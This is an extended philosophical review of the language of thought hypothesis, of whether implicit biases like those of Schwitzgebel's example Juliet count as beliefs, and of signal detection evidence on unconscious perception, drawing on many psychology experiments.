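Much of their evidence from vision concerns object files. An object file is a temporary representation that tracks one object as it moves and stores some of its features. In experiments like those Gordon and Irwin published in 2000, a viewer briefly sees a picture, such as one of an apple, inside one of the shapes on a screen. The picture disappears, the shapes move, and a word appears in one of them. Viewers respond faster to the word "apple" if it appears in the shape that had contained the apple. A picture and a printed word look nothing alike, so the object file seems to have stored the category. In Gordon and Irwin's earlier experiments with words, the benefit did not carry over to words that were merely associated, such as "bread" and "butter", which makes the effect hard to explain by association.

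Other experiments suggest that object files have separate parts. Brady and colleagues found that people who had seen a book could forget whether it was open and still remember its colour, or the reverse. People also remember the colour of one object as the colour of another. If they had stored a picture of each object, we would expect them to forget its features together and not to swap features between objects.

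Hafri and colleagues found signs of role-filler independence in how people see relations. Viewers looking for a picture of a phone in a cup were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. In another experiment, viewers saw a series of photographs in which one man did something to another, and had to report where the man in the blue shirt was. They were slower when he had just changed roles, for example from pushing someone to being kicked, although his role was irrelevant to the task.

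Block objects, in a commentary published with the article, that this evidence is about visual working memory, the short-term store that holds what a person has just seen. He thinks perception itself is iconic, meaning that it is more picture-like, with differences between representations mirroring degrees of difference in the world. When two objects at different places flicker in turn, people see a single object moving between them, and if the objects differ in size, they see it smoothly grow or shrink. The further apart the objects are, the longer the interval between flickers has to be, as though the represented object needed time to cover the distance. Block also cites an experiment by Bloem and colleagues that used a striped disk, which appears lower in contrast when a ring with stripes in the same direction surrounds it. This effect disappeared when viewers saw either the disk or the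 ring first and had to hold it in memory, so representations in working memory evidently lack a basic feature of perceptual ones.

In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum reply to the commentators that the object files people hold in memory also underlie apparent motion and the tracking of several objects at once, which are clearly visual. They add that they could give up this point and claim only that "visual cognition" uses a language of thought. That would be a substantial concession for anyone who wants one format to extend down to the earliest stages of vision, but they deny that it extends that far. Two other commentators, Adina Roskies and Colin Allen, had worried that the six properties were so easy to satisfy that even feature maps would have them. On Anne Treisman's theory, feature maps are early representations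 that register single features, such as colour, across the visual field. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that feature maps seem to have none of the six properties.

### Fast reasoning

Psychologists often distinguish slow, deliberate reasoning from fast, automatic judgment, which many of them have explained by association and rules of thumb. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that fast judgment is sensitive to logical form, using experiments in which validity conflicts with belief. For example:

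*All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. So whales can walk.*

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is unbelievable. Other arguments in these experiments are invalid but have believable conclusions, and the rest are either valid with believable conclusions or invalid with unbelievable ones. The experimenters ask some people whether the conclusion follows and others only whether it is believable.

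Fast judgment appears to be sensitive to logic. In experiments by Trippas, Handley and others, people judging only believability were slower and less confident when the logic conflicted with what they believed. They took longer to reject "whales can walk" when it followed from the premises than when it didn't. Bago and De Neys (2017) put people under severe time pressure and gave them something to remember, to minimize deliberate thought. Those who solved problems in which logic and belief conflicted mostly did so even under these constraints, and extra time added little to their accuracy. Reverberi and colleagues found that premises shown too briefly for people to notice could still trigger the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q".

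Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a single statement about a group changed people's implicit attitudes more than 37 pairings of the group with pleasant or unpleasant pictures did. This result is hard to explain if the attitudes are only associations.

These results count strongly against the view that automatic thinking is only association. They are less clear about the format of the mental representations involved. People might judge the whale argument by building a mental model of the situation it describes, or by noticing some feature of the wording that valid arguments usually share. Neither would require inner symbols for "all" or "if". The experiment with unnoticed premises is harder to explain by wording, though it tested a very simple inference.

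Gary Lupyan, in another of the commentaries, thinks that if logical operators underlay much of perception and reasoning, people would find logic easier than they do. Children under about five have great difficulty learning categories from even simple logical rules. Adults struggle with "either A or B but not both", and they do better when the features involved are easy to name, which suggests that they rely on a spoken language such as English. Lupyan and Lilia Rissman had people sort pictures by a rule they had to discover, based on who was acting and who was acted upon. About 40% failed to discover it in the time they had. The rest applied it more readily to people who looked like typical agents, although a role that is independent of its filler should apply equally to everyone.

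Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that many errors come from how the mind stores and uses beliefs, not from their format. The distinction is reasonable, since someone can write down a proof in perfect notation and still lose her place in it. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If correct answers are evidence for logical symbols, wrong answers should be some evidence against them unless we have independent reason to blame memory or attention. Bago and De Neys provide a little such reason for the people who answered correctly, but not for the many who didn't.

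### Infants and other animals

Infants and other animals can't avow anything, so evidence that they think in a sentence-like format would show that the format doesn't depend on avowal. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues begin with how these animals represent objects. Wood and Wood raised newborn chicks without any movable objects and then showed them a single virtual object, which turned all the way round for some chicks and through only 11.25 degrees for others. Both groups recognized it equally well from new angles, which suggests that they had stored something more abstract than a view of it. Bumblebees that had touched an object in the dark could later recognize it by sight.

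Evidence about categories in infants is weaker. In a 1996 experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, infants watched a duck and then a ball appear from behind a screen and go back. If the screen came down to reveal only one object, 12-month-olds looked longer, as if they had expected two, but 10-month-olds did not. Stavans and Baillargeon later found that even 4-month-olds succeeded if they were first shown what each object was for, such as a marker that drew and a knife that cut. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that the younger infants in the first experiment had the categories but could not use them without help. Xu disputes the evidence that 4-month-olds represent categories as specific as knives and markers, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues grant that the evidence isn't decisive before 12 months.

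The largest dispute is about logic. When an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups, A and B, and shows that A is empty, many animals and two-year-old children choose B. They may have used a disjunctive syllogism, reasoning that the treat was in A or B, that it wasn't in A, and that it must therefore be in B. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, argues that there is no good evidence of such reasoning without language. A child might instead think "maybe A" and "maybe B" separately, and drop the first thought when A turns out to be empty.

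Carey and Shilpa Mody designed a harder test with four cups. The experimenter hides one sticker in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then shows that one cup in the first pair is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. Someone who completes the syllogism should always choose the certain cup, while someone who only avoids the empty one and guesses among the other three will choose it 33% of the time. Carey thinks young children imagine a sticker in one cup of the second pair and treat that as knowing where it is, so they choose the certain cup half the time. Children of two and a half choose it exactly half the time, and so do about 80% of three-year-olds. A later experiment found the same pattern in chimpanzees.

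However, an African grey parrot called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version of the task. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this to show that disjunction is possible without language, and they suggest that young children fail because the task overloads their memory. They also cite Alderete and Xu (2023), who used two transparent gumball machines, one that might produce the gumball the child wanted and one that was certain to. Three-year-olds chose correctly about 90% of the time, which is good evidence that they can prefer a certainty to a possibility when there is less to remember. But the children could see what was in the machines, so they may not have needed to rule anything out. Three-year-olds also already speak, so their success doesn't show that disjunction is possible without language.

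The main evidence for younger infants is an experiment by Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018). Infants of 12 months saw a snake and a ball go behind a screen, and then a cup scooped up one of them without revealing which. When the snake appeared from behind the screen, the infants' pupils dilated and they looked towards the cup. They looked longer at the final scene if the cup turned out to contain the snake. Adults who reasoned their way to the answer showed the same eye movements. Carey thinks the infants only had to remember that there were two objects and match each one to what they saw. On this account, once they had matched the snake, the ball was left over, so they didn't need to think that the object in the cup was not the snake.

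Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that adults would then presumably be matching too, even though adults can reason logically. That seems quite possible, since adults don't need logic for every task they could use it on. Carey also has evidence that infants lack negation. Fourteen-month-olds who saw someone always reach for a ball learned that she wanted it, but those who saw her reach for anything except the ball did not learn that she was avoiding it. Half the time, 15-month-olds looking for a toy choose a container they have just seen is empty. At 17 months they avoid the empty container, and this is about when children begin to understand "no" and "not". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues ask why three-year-olds still choose the certain cup only half the time if learning those words explains the success at 17 months.

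Hochmann (2023), in *Incomplete language-of-thought in infancy*, raises a similar doubt about relations. Infants can recognize that two new things are the same. They might do this by combining a symbol for sameness with symbols for the two objects, or they might use a pattern such as "X X", in which the repeated X conveys sameness although no symbol stands for it. He found that infants could represent sameness for no more than four individuals, which makes more sense if they need a separate X for each. Matching a pair of identical squares to a pair of identical circles should also be easy with a symbol for sameness, but he notes that children can't do it until they are about four, and then only when they use the words "same" and "different".

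In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that children may have to learn negation and disjunction along with the words for them. This is consistent with their view that different species and ages may have different languages of thought. But if the logical symbols come from spoken language, only creatures that can talk have that part of the format, which is close to what McDowell would expect. This would not affect the evidence that other animals represent objects abstractly.

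### Is it a format or a useful description?

Attah and Machery, in their commentary, object to the inference from the six properties to a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept many other formats, and some of these share some of the properties. Finding a property is therefore evidence for a language of thought only to the extent that other formats would be less likely to produce it. In terms of probability, with L for "this system uses a language of thought" and E for the evidence:

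*P(L | E) / P(not-L | E) = [P(E | L) / P(E | not-L)] × [P(L) / P(not-L)]*

Suppose, for illustration, that a language of thought would produce each property with a probability of 0.9 and other formats with a probability of 0.6. Finding one property would then multiply the odds in favour of a language of thought by 1.5, and finding four independent properties would multiply them by about 5. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually define predicate–argument structure so that it requires discrete constituents and role-filler independence. Finding these three together is therefore less surprising than finding three independent properties, and the true figure would be lower. Attah and Machery count only four of the six properties in object files, and three in implicit attitudes.

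Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that critics should describe a specific alternative for each case and show that it explains the data better. That is a fair request, but a critic can point out that the evidence is weaker than it looks without having a finished alternative. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have a better answer to the complaint that role-filler independence is too easy to find. In the experiments they cite, people had already bound the features to the right objects and confused them later, in memory. This suggests that the features were still separate parts, whereas a visual system could put the wrong colour and shape together at the start in any format.

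Another objection is that a language of thought may be only a useful level of description. David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the representations and steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). Piantadosi and colleagues (2016) taught adults invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. They compared the adults' learning with several computer models. The models that combined a full set of logical operators with quantifiers such as "all" and "some" fitted best, and models that relied on similarity to earlier examples fitted poorly. But Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy object that a model can correctly describe what people tend to learn without describing how they learn it. A neural network trained in the right way can show the same tendencies without containing symbols for logical operators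 or quantifiers.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that a model's success doesn't show what is in the head, and say they rely mainly on experiments. At least one of these experiments bears on the steps people go through. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues wrote descriptions of geometrical shapes in an artificial language. People took longer to memorize a shape, and to recognize it afterwards, the longer its shortest description was. We would expect this if people store something like the description, but it doesn't prove that they do, because shapes with long descriptions may be harder to process in any format.

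Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also admit that they don't know whether the six properties constitute a language of thought or are only signs of a deeper mechanism. If they constitute one, a network with no obvious symbols inside could still have a language of thought if it had the properties. The hypothesis would then be true of more systems but explain less about how they work.

### What a shared format would establish

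The evidence could support three conclusions about states that nobody avows: that they represent something, that they have the same format as avowed thoughts, or that they are the same kind of state as avowed thoughts. The first has the best support. It doesn't depend on the language of thought hypothesis, since Shea and Millikan explain how the state that registers depth can be wrong without saying whether it is more like a sentence or a dial.

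To show that avowed and unavowed states share a format, we also need to know the format of avowed thoughts. Louise Antony, another commentator, argues that beliefs are sentence-like because separate symbols for Superman and Clark Kent would explain Lois Lane's behaviour, much as Block's two symbols for Venus would explain the sleeping girl's belief. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues add that perception has to pass information to thought, which would be simpler if some perceptual representations were already in the same format, though a system that translated between formats would also work. These arguments and the experiments on object files make a partly shared format plausible. But Hafri and two colleagues, who support the hypothesis for vision, doubt that perception has logical connectives. They suggest that it may be able to represent that something is red but not that it isn't red.

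Even a completely shared format would not make an object file a belief. On Fodor's own theory, believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining involve the same inner sentence, and differ in how the mind uses it. The mind doesn't use an object file as it uses a belief, because the file, like the measure of disparity, doesn't respond to what the person thinks. Suppose an animator watches her own film, in which a red disk slides behind a wall and a green one comes out the other side at the right moment. She knows that she drew two disks, but her visual system still treats them as one object that has changed colour.

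## What a person believes when avowal and behaviour conflict

A biased reaction like the manager's is harder to classify than the animator's object file. It can shape her judgments and decisions much as a belief would, even though she sincerely denies what it suggests. Philosophers disagree about whether it has the functional role of a belief and about what, if anything, it represents. Phenomenal consciousness is also relevant because, on one account, having a belief consists partly in being disposed to feel certain ways.

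Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. After studying the research on race and intelligence, she concluded that all races are equally intelligent, and she argues for this sincerely and vehemently. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white one, and this affects her grading. She needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant for an office job is clever, and she expects less wit from a black cashier. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

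Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent?

### Believing what one says

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) uses "intellectualism" for the view that sincerely endorsing something on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Saul Kripke held that a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes what it says. L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. By either standard, Juliet believes in equality and can easily know that she does.

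An intellectualist must then explain what produces Juliet's other reactions. Tamar Gendler's answer is "alief", her word for the state behind habitual and automatic responses. In her best-known example, a man on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon trembles even though he knows the glass will hold him. Gendler says that he believes he is safe but has an alief that conflicts with this belief. If he learned that the glass was cracked, he would immediately stop believing he was safe, but no assurance from the staff stops his trembling. She argues that beliefs respond immediately to a person's overall evidence, whereas aliefs change only as habits do. On this view, Juliet has an egalitarian belief and a racist alief.

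Aaron Zimmerman reaches the same conclusion by considering how we treat people. If a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, we don't call him ignorant or try to persuade him that it has moved. Schwitzgebel replies that our responses to Juliet are divided. We can praise her for how she assessed the research but not for deep egalitarian convictions, and we can criticise her for what she assumes about black students.

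Schwitzgebel also thinks that Gendler draws the line between evidence and habit too sharply. Someone who switches car parks may turn the right way out of the office the next day without thinking. And many liberals would be slow to give up their judgment about racial equality if good evidence against it appeared, because that judgment is tied to their politics. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* adds the case of a baseball fielder who uses what he sees to run to the right spot but can't say where the ball will land. The paper also cites a 1999 experiment in which Halberstadt and Levine asked basketball experts to predict the result of a game, and those who had to analyse their reasons first were less accurate.

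These examples don't show that endorsed opinions and automatic responses follow the evidence equally well, so Gendler could still claim that they differ in degree. Her account suits the man on the walkway, and Schwitzgebel agrees that the man believes the glass is solid, since little besides his trembling suggests otherwise. But Juliet's bias affects how clever she judges particular people to be, and she acts on those judgments when she grades and hires, so calling the source of those judgments an alief makes it seem more like the man's trembling than it is.

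### Believing what one's conduct shows

David Hunter gives the opposite verdict in at least some cases of this kind. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's goals if it were true. On this account, Juliet would believe that black people are less intelligent and would be alienated from that belief, as the woman in the earlier example was from her distrust of her sister. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose, he would lean this way, because Juliet's daily behaviour matters more to her students than the side she takes in debates.

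He objects that she also argues for equality, reasons from it when she reflects, and is shocked by openly racist remarks. In doing so, she treats the world as if the races were equal. Anyone who rejects a belief as false lacks part of the disposition that Hunter equates with having it. This is a fair criticism of Hunter's definition, though Hunter could still say that the rest of the disposition is enough for belief.

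Darrell Rowbottom suggests that some people's beliefs shift with the situation. Juliet would believe in equality during a debate and lose confidence in it when she looks round her classroom. The proposal works less well if she is marking a black student's essay arguing that the races are equally intelligent, because she could agree with the conclusion and undervalue the essay at the same moment. It also doesn't settle what she believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor students. It works better for another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, who reads that a bridge on his route to work has closed, sets off towards it the next morning, and remembers the closure only when he sees the bridge.

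### Belief as a pattern in the whole person

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between, so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in racial equality or that she doesn't.

He bases this on dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as people who believe it typically do. Gilbert Ryle's example was the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this says so and objects when others deny it, but also skates warily, shudders and imagines accidents. Ryle is often read as a behaviourist, but Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, explicitly includes dispositions to have experiences and to draw conclusions. Someone who believes the ice is thin would feel surprised, not just look surprised, if a lorry drove across it safely.

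If belief is a cluster of dispositions, a person can have only some of them. Sometimes a missing disposition doesn't count against the belief. A skater who doesn't warn others about thin ice because he would enjoy watching them fall in still believes that the ice is thin. But we can't excuse every missing disposition in this way, or we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Some people will therefore have many of the dispositions and lack many others, and there is no exact point at which belief begins. We already accept this about other traits. A computer that crashes only after a print job is neither simply stable nor simply unstable, and it is more accurate to describe when it crashes.

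In a particular conversation, a simple answer about what Juliet believes may still be enough. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, "she doesn't think we're as smart" is a fair summary. We couldn't replace both answers with a degree of confidence, such as saying she is 60 per cent sure that the races are equal, because she has no doubt when she considers the matter, yet she reacts as if they were not.

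This account is attractive because it includes everything we would ordinarily count as evidence about what someone believes. Her avowal, surprise, grading and inferences all count. A sentence stored in her brain would not settle what she believes, since it might have little effect on how she lives. Schwitzgebel points out that even representationalists don't treat every stored content as a belief. Nobody believes the representations in their early visual system, for example. To be a belief, a representation has to be connected with the rest of the mind in the right way, and it can be partly connected.

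Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives a further argument against identifying beliefs with stored representations. He imagines that Cynthia knows there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She also seems to believe that there are at least three bottles there, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. If nine features of the situation can each take ten values, there are 10⁹ such beliefs. Even if she stored only 1 per cent of them, she would need ten million representations for one small set of facts.

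A representationalist can say that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and that the others are tacit, meaning that she could quickly derive them. But people can quickly derive things they don't yet believe. Anyone who knows the digit-sum test for divisibility by 3 can work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Before doing the sum, most people are only disposed to believe this. Schwitzgebel also doubts that psychologists could find out which of Cynthia's beliefs are the core ones. The first problem seems manageable, because "believes" might be vague about how easily a person must be able to derive something to count as believing it. The doubt about testing is more serious for anyone who says that the stored sentence is the belief.

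### Two beliefs in separate stores

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation of it, and that psychologists have to discover which relation. They think the mind literally stores beliefs, but not all in one place. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that it was parallel to the railway, and that the railway ran east–west. On their view, people can hold inconsistent beliefs like these because the mind stores them in separate fragments and uses them at different times.

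Juliet, then, believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. She draws on the egalitarian belief when she speaks and plans, and the racist belief guides her less deliberate behaviour. Brie Gertler also seems to accept that people in such cases have contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel complains that attributing both beliefs to Juliet only invites confusion until someone explains in which respects she acts like an egalitarian, and that after this explanation the attribution adds nothing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it does add something, because it describes how her mind is organised.

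Philosophers who take beliefs to be stored representations have a good reply to some supposed cases of in-between belief. In one such case, a man gradually forgets an old acquaintance's name over several decades. First he can't recall it unaided, and later he can't pick it out from a list. Schwitzgebel sees no moment at which the belief ended. But the name may still be stored in the man's memory after he has lost most of his access to it, and access comes in degrees. A psychologist could test what helps him retrieve it.

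Their main argument is that stored representations explain what dispositions only describe. In a 1956 study, Bruner and colleagues found that people were quicker and more accurate when told to make a pile of spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. If the second group's belief about the task contains symbols for "not", the extra work of processing them slows the group down. A dispositionalist can say that this group is disposed to sort slowly, which is true but doesn't explain why.

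Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also draw evidence from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with new information. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a while and then paid them either $20 or $1 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 said they had liked the task more than the people paid $20 did. According to dissonance theory, $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie but $1 did not, so the people paid $1 had evidence that they had done something bad. This conflicted with their belief that they were good, and they escaped the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been enjoyable. Similarly, when people choose between two things they had ranked almost equally, they later rank the chosen one higher. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens even in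 patients with amnesia who can't form new explicit memories.

They also cite the sleeper effect, in which a message that people at first rejected because of its source gains influence over the following weeks. A stored message that has lost its connection with its source would explain this, but it is hard to see why an unexercised disposition would grow stronger.

The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that psychology can do without representations, but it does less to show that beliefs are representations. Replying in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) compares belief with extraversion. Something inside extraverts must explain why they behave as they do, but we don't define extraversion as having an internal switch set to "E". Scientists could discover such a switch, just as they could discover that people who believe something always store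 a representation of it. Until then, he would rather define belief in a way that leaves this open.

Dissonance research also doesn't quite fit the two-store account of Juliet. Separate storage is meant to explain why contradictory beliefs survive, but dissonance requires both to be active together. Juliet often thinks about her bias, so her two beliefs should often produce dissonance. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that people relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest and needn't resolve the contradiction. That may be true, but then the theory is compatible with almost anything Juliet does next.

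### Whether reasons change implicit attitudes

Experiments might show whether a state like Juliet's behaves like a belief. Many use the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. A white person's score might reflect how much faster she is when black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief explains that "implicit" here describes the kind of test, not the structure of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* also takes no position on what such tests assess.

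Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, derives a prediction from the common view that the state is an association between two ideas. The association should weaken if a person repeatedly encounters one idea without the other, or with something of the opposite value, but giving her an argument should have no effect on it.

*A Patchier Picture Still* (Stammers, 2017) reviews several experiments that go against this prediction. Gregg and colleagues (2006) told half their participants in a sentence that one invented tribe was peaceful and another savage. The other half completed 240 trials that paired the tribes with words matching these descriptions. Both groups formed equally strong implicit attitudes. When the experimenters reversed the descriptions, a new sentence partly changed the first group's attitudes, but many further pairings had no effect on the second group's.

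In a study by Briñol and colleagues (2008), people read either a strong argument for hiring African American professors, which cited their academic merits, or a weak one about the university's image. Those who read the strong argument showed less bias on a later test, although both texts mentioned African American professors equally often. Gawronski and colleagues (2005) showed people photographs of strangers and told them whom each stranger liked or disliked. Participants who disliked a stranger came to favour the people that stranger disliked. If they had merely added up negative associations, they should have disliked those people even more.

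None of these results is decisive alone. An argument about academic merit also pairs a group with admirable qualities, which might build a new association. Madva, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias* cites, argues that associations can form and change rapidly, so a single sentence might be enough. The enemy-of-an-enemy result is harder to explain this way, though Neil Levy objects that the participants saw everything consciously and may have formed ordinary opinions that then influenced the test. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that implicit attitudes are only associations. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, warns against concluding that they must be beliefs. He argues that if reasoning does change them, both the associative view and its recent rival are false, and a more mixed or modest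 view should replace them.

Most of these participants were also forming opinions about strangers or imaginary tribes, while Juliet has had her reactions for most of her life. Research on real groups is less encouraging. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine brief interventions against implicit racial preferences with 6,321 participants. All nine reduced the preferences immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 492 studies with 87,418 participants, Forscher and colleagues found that procedures could change scores on implicit measures, usually slightly, but found little evidence that behaviour changed as a result.

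Gendler would expect attitudes to return after a brief lesson. So would Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, since a new belief in one fragment of the mind needn't erase an old one in another. Their return therefore counts mainly against the simplest version of the claim that Juliet believes what her conduct shows, on which good evidence should permanently revise her racist belief. Even against that version the evidence is weak, because many ordinary beliefs survive good evidence too.

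### Prediction, stability and self-knowledge

If a test reveals what people believe, it should predict what they do. In a meta-analysis that Stammers cites, Oswald and colleagues (2013) found that scores on the Implicit Association Test accounted for about 2.5 per cent of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Kurdi and colleagues (2019) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.1, with higher values in studies where the test and the behaviour were closely matched.

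Levy points out that a small effect is still an effect, and Stammers adds that many small slights can accumulate over a lifetime. Both are right, but the figures make it unreasonable to infer one person's beliefs from her score. The figures don't count against Schwitzgebel's description of Juliet, because he describes a broad pattern in how she treats people and says in a note that a biased score alone might not justify calling someone racist in the way she is. The test can't show how many real people have such a consistent pattern.

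The scores are also fairly unstable. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) tested the same people twice, one or two months apart. Results on implicit measures correlated at 0.54 on average, and answers to direct questions about the same topics at 0.75. Rowbottom's idea that beliefs shift with the situation could explain the lower correlation, but so could noisy measurement, which is likely in a test that depends on differences of a fraction of a second. A person's score could therefore change even if her belief stayed the same.

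People seem to know more about their implicit attitudes than the word "implicit" suggests. Hahn and colleagues (2014) described a test of implicit attitudes to students and asked them to predict their own results for five social groups. The typical student's predictions correlated with their results at above 0.5, even though the results agreed poorly with the attitudes the students professed. The students also predicted their own results better than they could have from a general idea of how people respond.

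This counts against treating such attitudes as beliefs that are wholly hidden from the believer, but it doesn't show that people can avow them. A student might predict a biased score because she feels slightly uneasy when she sees certain faces, or because she remembers how she has behaved. In either case she may be inferring the attitude from evidence about herself. The result fits Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who can know about her reactions without endorsing them, but is also compatible with aliefs and with separate stores.

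### Levy's patchy endorsements

Levy accepts that implicit attitudes have propositional structure, so they can represent how things are related and not just link two ideas. But he denies that they are beliefs, because they lack a belief's inferential integration. They respond to some contents but not to others, so he treats them as a separate category, "patchy endorsements". In one study he cites, people formed implicit attitudes to fictional characters from what they were told, and kept those attitudes after learning that the information was wrong. In others, people's implicit responses were insensitive to negation.

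Stammers thinks Levy must claim both that every belief responds to content more widely than any implicit attitude does, and that there is a noticeable gap between the least responsive belief and the most responsive implicit attitude. She rejects both claims and suggests that the two kinds of attitude overlap on a continuum. A teenager in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* says that he needn't work hard to get a good job. He would change his mind if his friends told him that the job market was tougher now, but not if his parents did. We would still call his view a belief, though its responsiveness to content looks quite patchy.

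Some of Stammers's evidence from the other end of the continuum is less helpful. She cites experiments in which people said "two" faster after "9 − 4 − 3" had appeared too briefly for them to notice. Even if such effects are reliable, a fleeting state that leads to the number two has little in common with a lasting attitude to a social group. The enemy-of-an-enemy experiment is more relevant. Her objection to a sharp boundary is convincing, but Levy could accept it and still say that a typical implicit attitude, like stored grammar, differs greatly from a typical belief.

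Both assume that the state has a roughly sentence-like content. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, denies this. He proposes that mental imagery comes between seeing a person and reacting to her. He defines mental imagery as perceptual processing that sensory input doesn't directly trigger. Such an image would still be a representation, but in a different format. The experiments with arguments and sentences don't rule this out, because what people read might change what they imagine.

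### What the word "belief" is for

Gendler, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Levy and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything Juliet will do and feel and still disagree about what she believes. Part of their disagreement is empirical, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that one stored representation produces her avowals and another her biased judgments, which could turn out to be false. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism (2016)*, Schwitzgebel imagines scientists finding the structure that people have if they believe their daughter is at school, and says he would then abandon dispositionalism.

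The rest of the question depends on what we want to use the word "belief" for. Schwitzgebel openly chooses his account for practical reasons. If philosophers say that people believe whatever they sincerely endorse, he fears that those with the right opinions about race will feel they have nothing left to do. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who passionately insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors. Daniel defers to doctors and engineers, but he is condescending to the man clearing tables, even while telling him how valuable his work is. Schwitzgebel wants a concept of belief that leads Daniel to examine how he lives.

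An intellectualist could want Daniel to ask the same thing and think her account is better at getting him to ask it. If he really believes that the workers deserve respect, his conduct falls short of a standard he accepts, and his friends can hold him to it. Telling him that he only half believes it might excuse his conduct. This fits Moran's work on avowal, which treats stating a belief as taking on a commitment. But Daniel has made that commitment whether or not he fully believes what he said, so his friends could hold him to it without settling whether he does.

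Neither moral consideration is relevant to a psychologist who wants to know why Daniel's manner changes when a waiter approaches. She needs to know what state causes the change and what would alter it, and she may find it useful to call that state a belief if it takes part in enough of his reasoning. A restaurant owner deciding whether to put Daniel in charge of the staff would do better to watch him at work than to ask him what he believes.

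## Whether perception can represent without being conscious

Juliet can notice her surprise when a black student makes a good point, even though she disowns that surprise. Many psychologists think that people also perceive things without experiencing them. If they are right, mental representation extends beyond phenomenal consciousness in whole people, not only in subsystems like the one that measures disparity.

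To show that perception can represent without being conscious, an experimenter has to find a state that represents something for a person while she has no experience of it. The experimenter can ask her whether she experienced it, but her answer also depends on how sure she likes to be before she says yes.

### Cautious observers

Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, revisits experiments that Boris Sidis published in 1898. People complained that they couldn't see what Sidis was showing them, yet they guessed what it was more often than expected by chance. Sidis concluded that everyone has a "secondary subwaking self", which perceives what the waking self misses. Psychologists later gave the simpler explanation that these people may have had faint conscious perceptions, which were good enough for guessing but too weak for them to say they had seen anything.

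This explanation uses signal detection theory. Suppose a woman is watching for a faint line. Her visual system responds a little even when there is no line, and the strength of the response varies from trial to trial. Let the responses without a line average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and let the line raise the average to 1.5. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1.5. She says "yes" only when the response is stronger than some criterion, which she can set high or low.

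The experimenter can also show the line in one of two intervals and make her say which. She then needs no criterion, because she can pick the interval with the stronger response. If Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below *x*, she will be right this often:

*proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.06) ≈ 0.86*

| Her criterion | Says "yes" when the line is there | Says "yes" when it isn't | Picks the right interval |
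|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0.75) | 77% | 23% | 86% |
| Cautious (2.75) | 11% | 0.3% | 86% |

With the cautious criterion, she denies seeing nine lines out of ten but still picks the right interval 86% of the time. The same signal produces both results, even though together they look like perception without awareness. The criterion problem is that we can't tell from her denials whether she experienced nothing or experienced something that fell short of her standard for saying yes.

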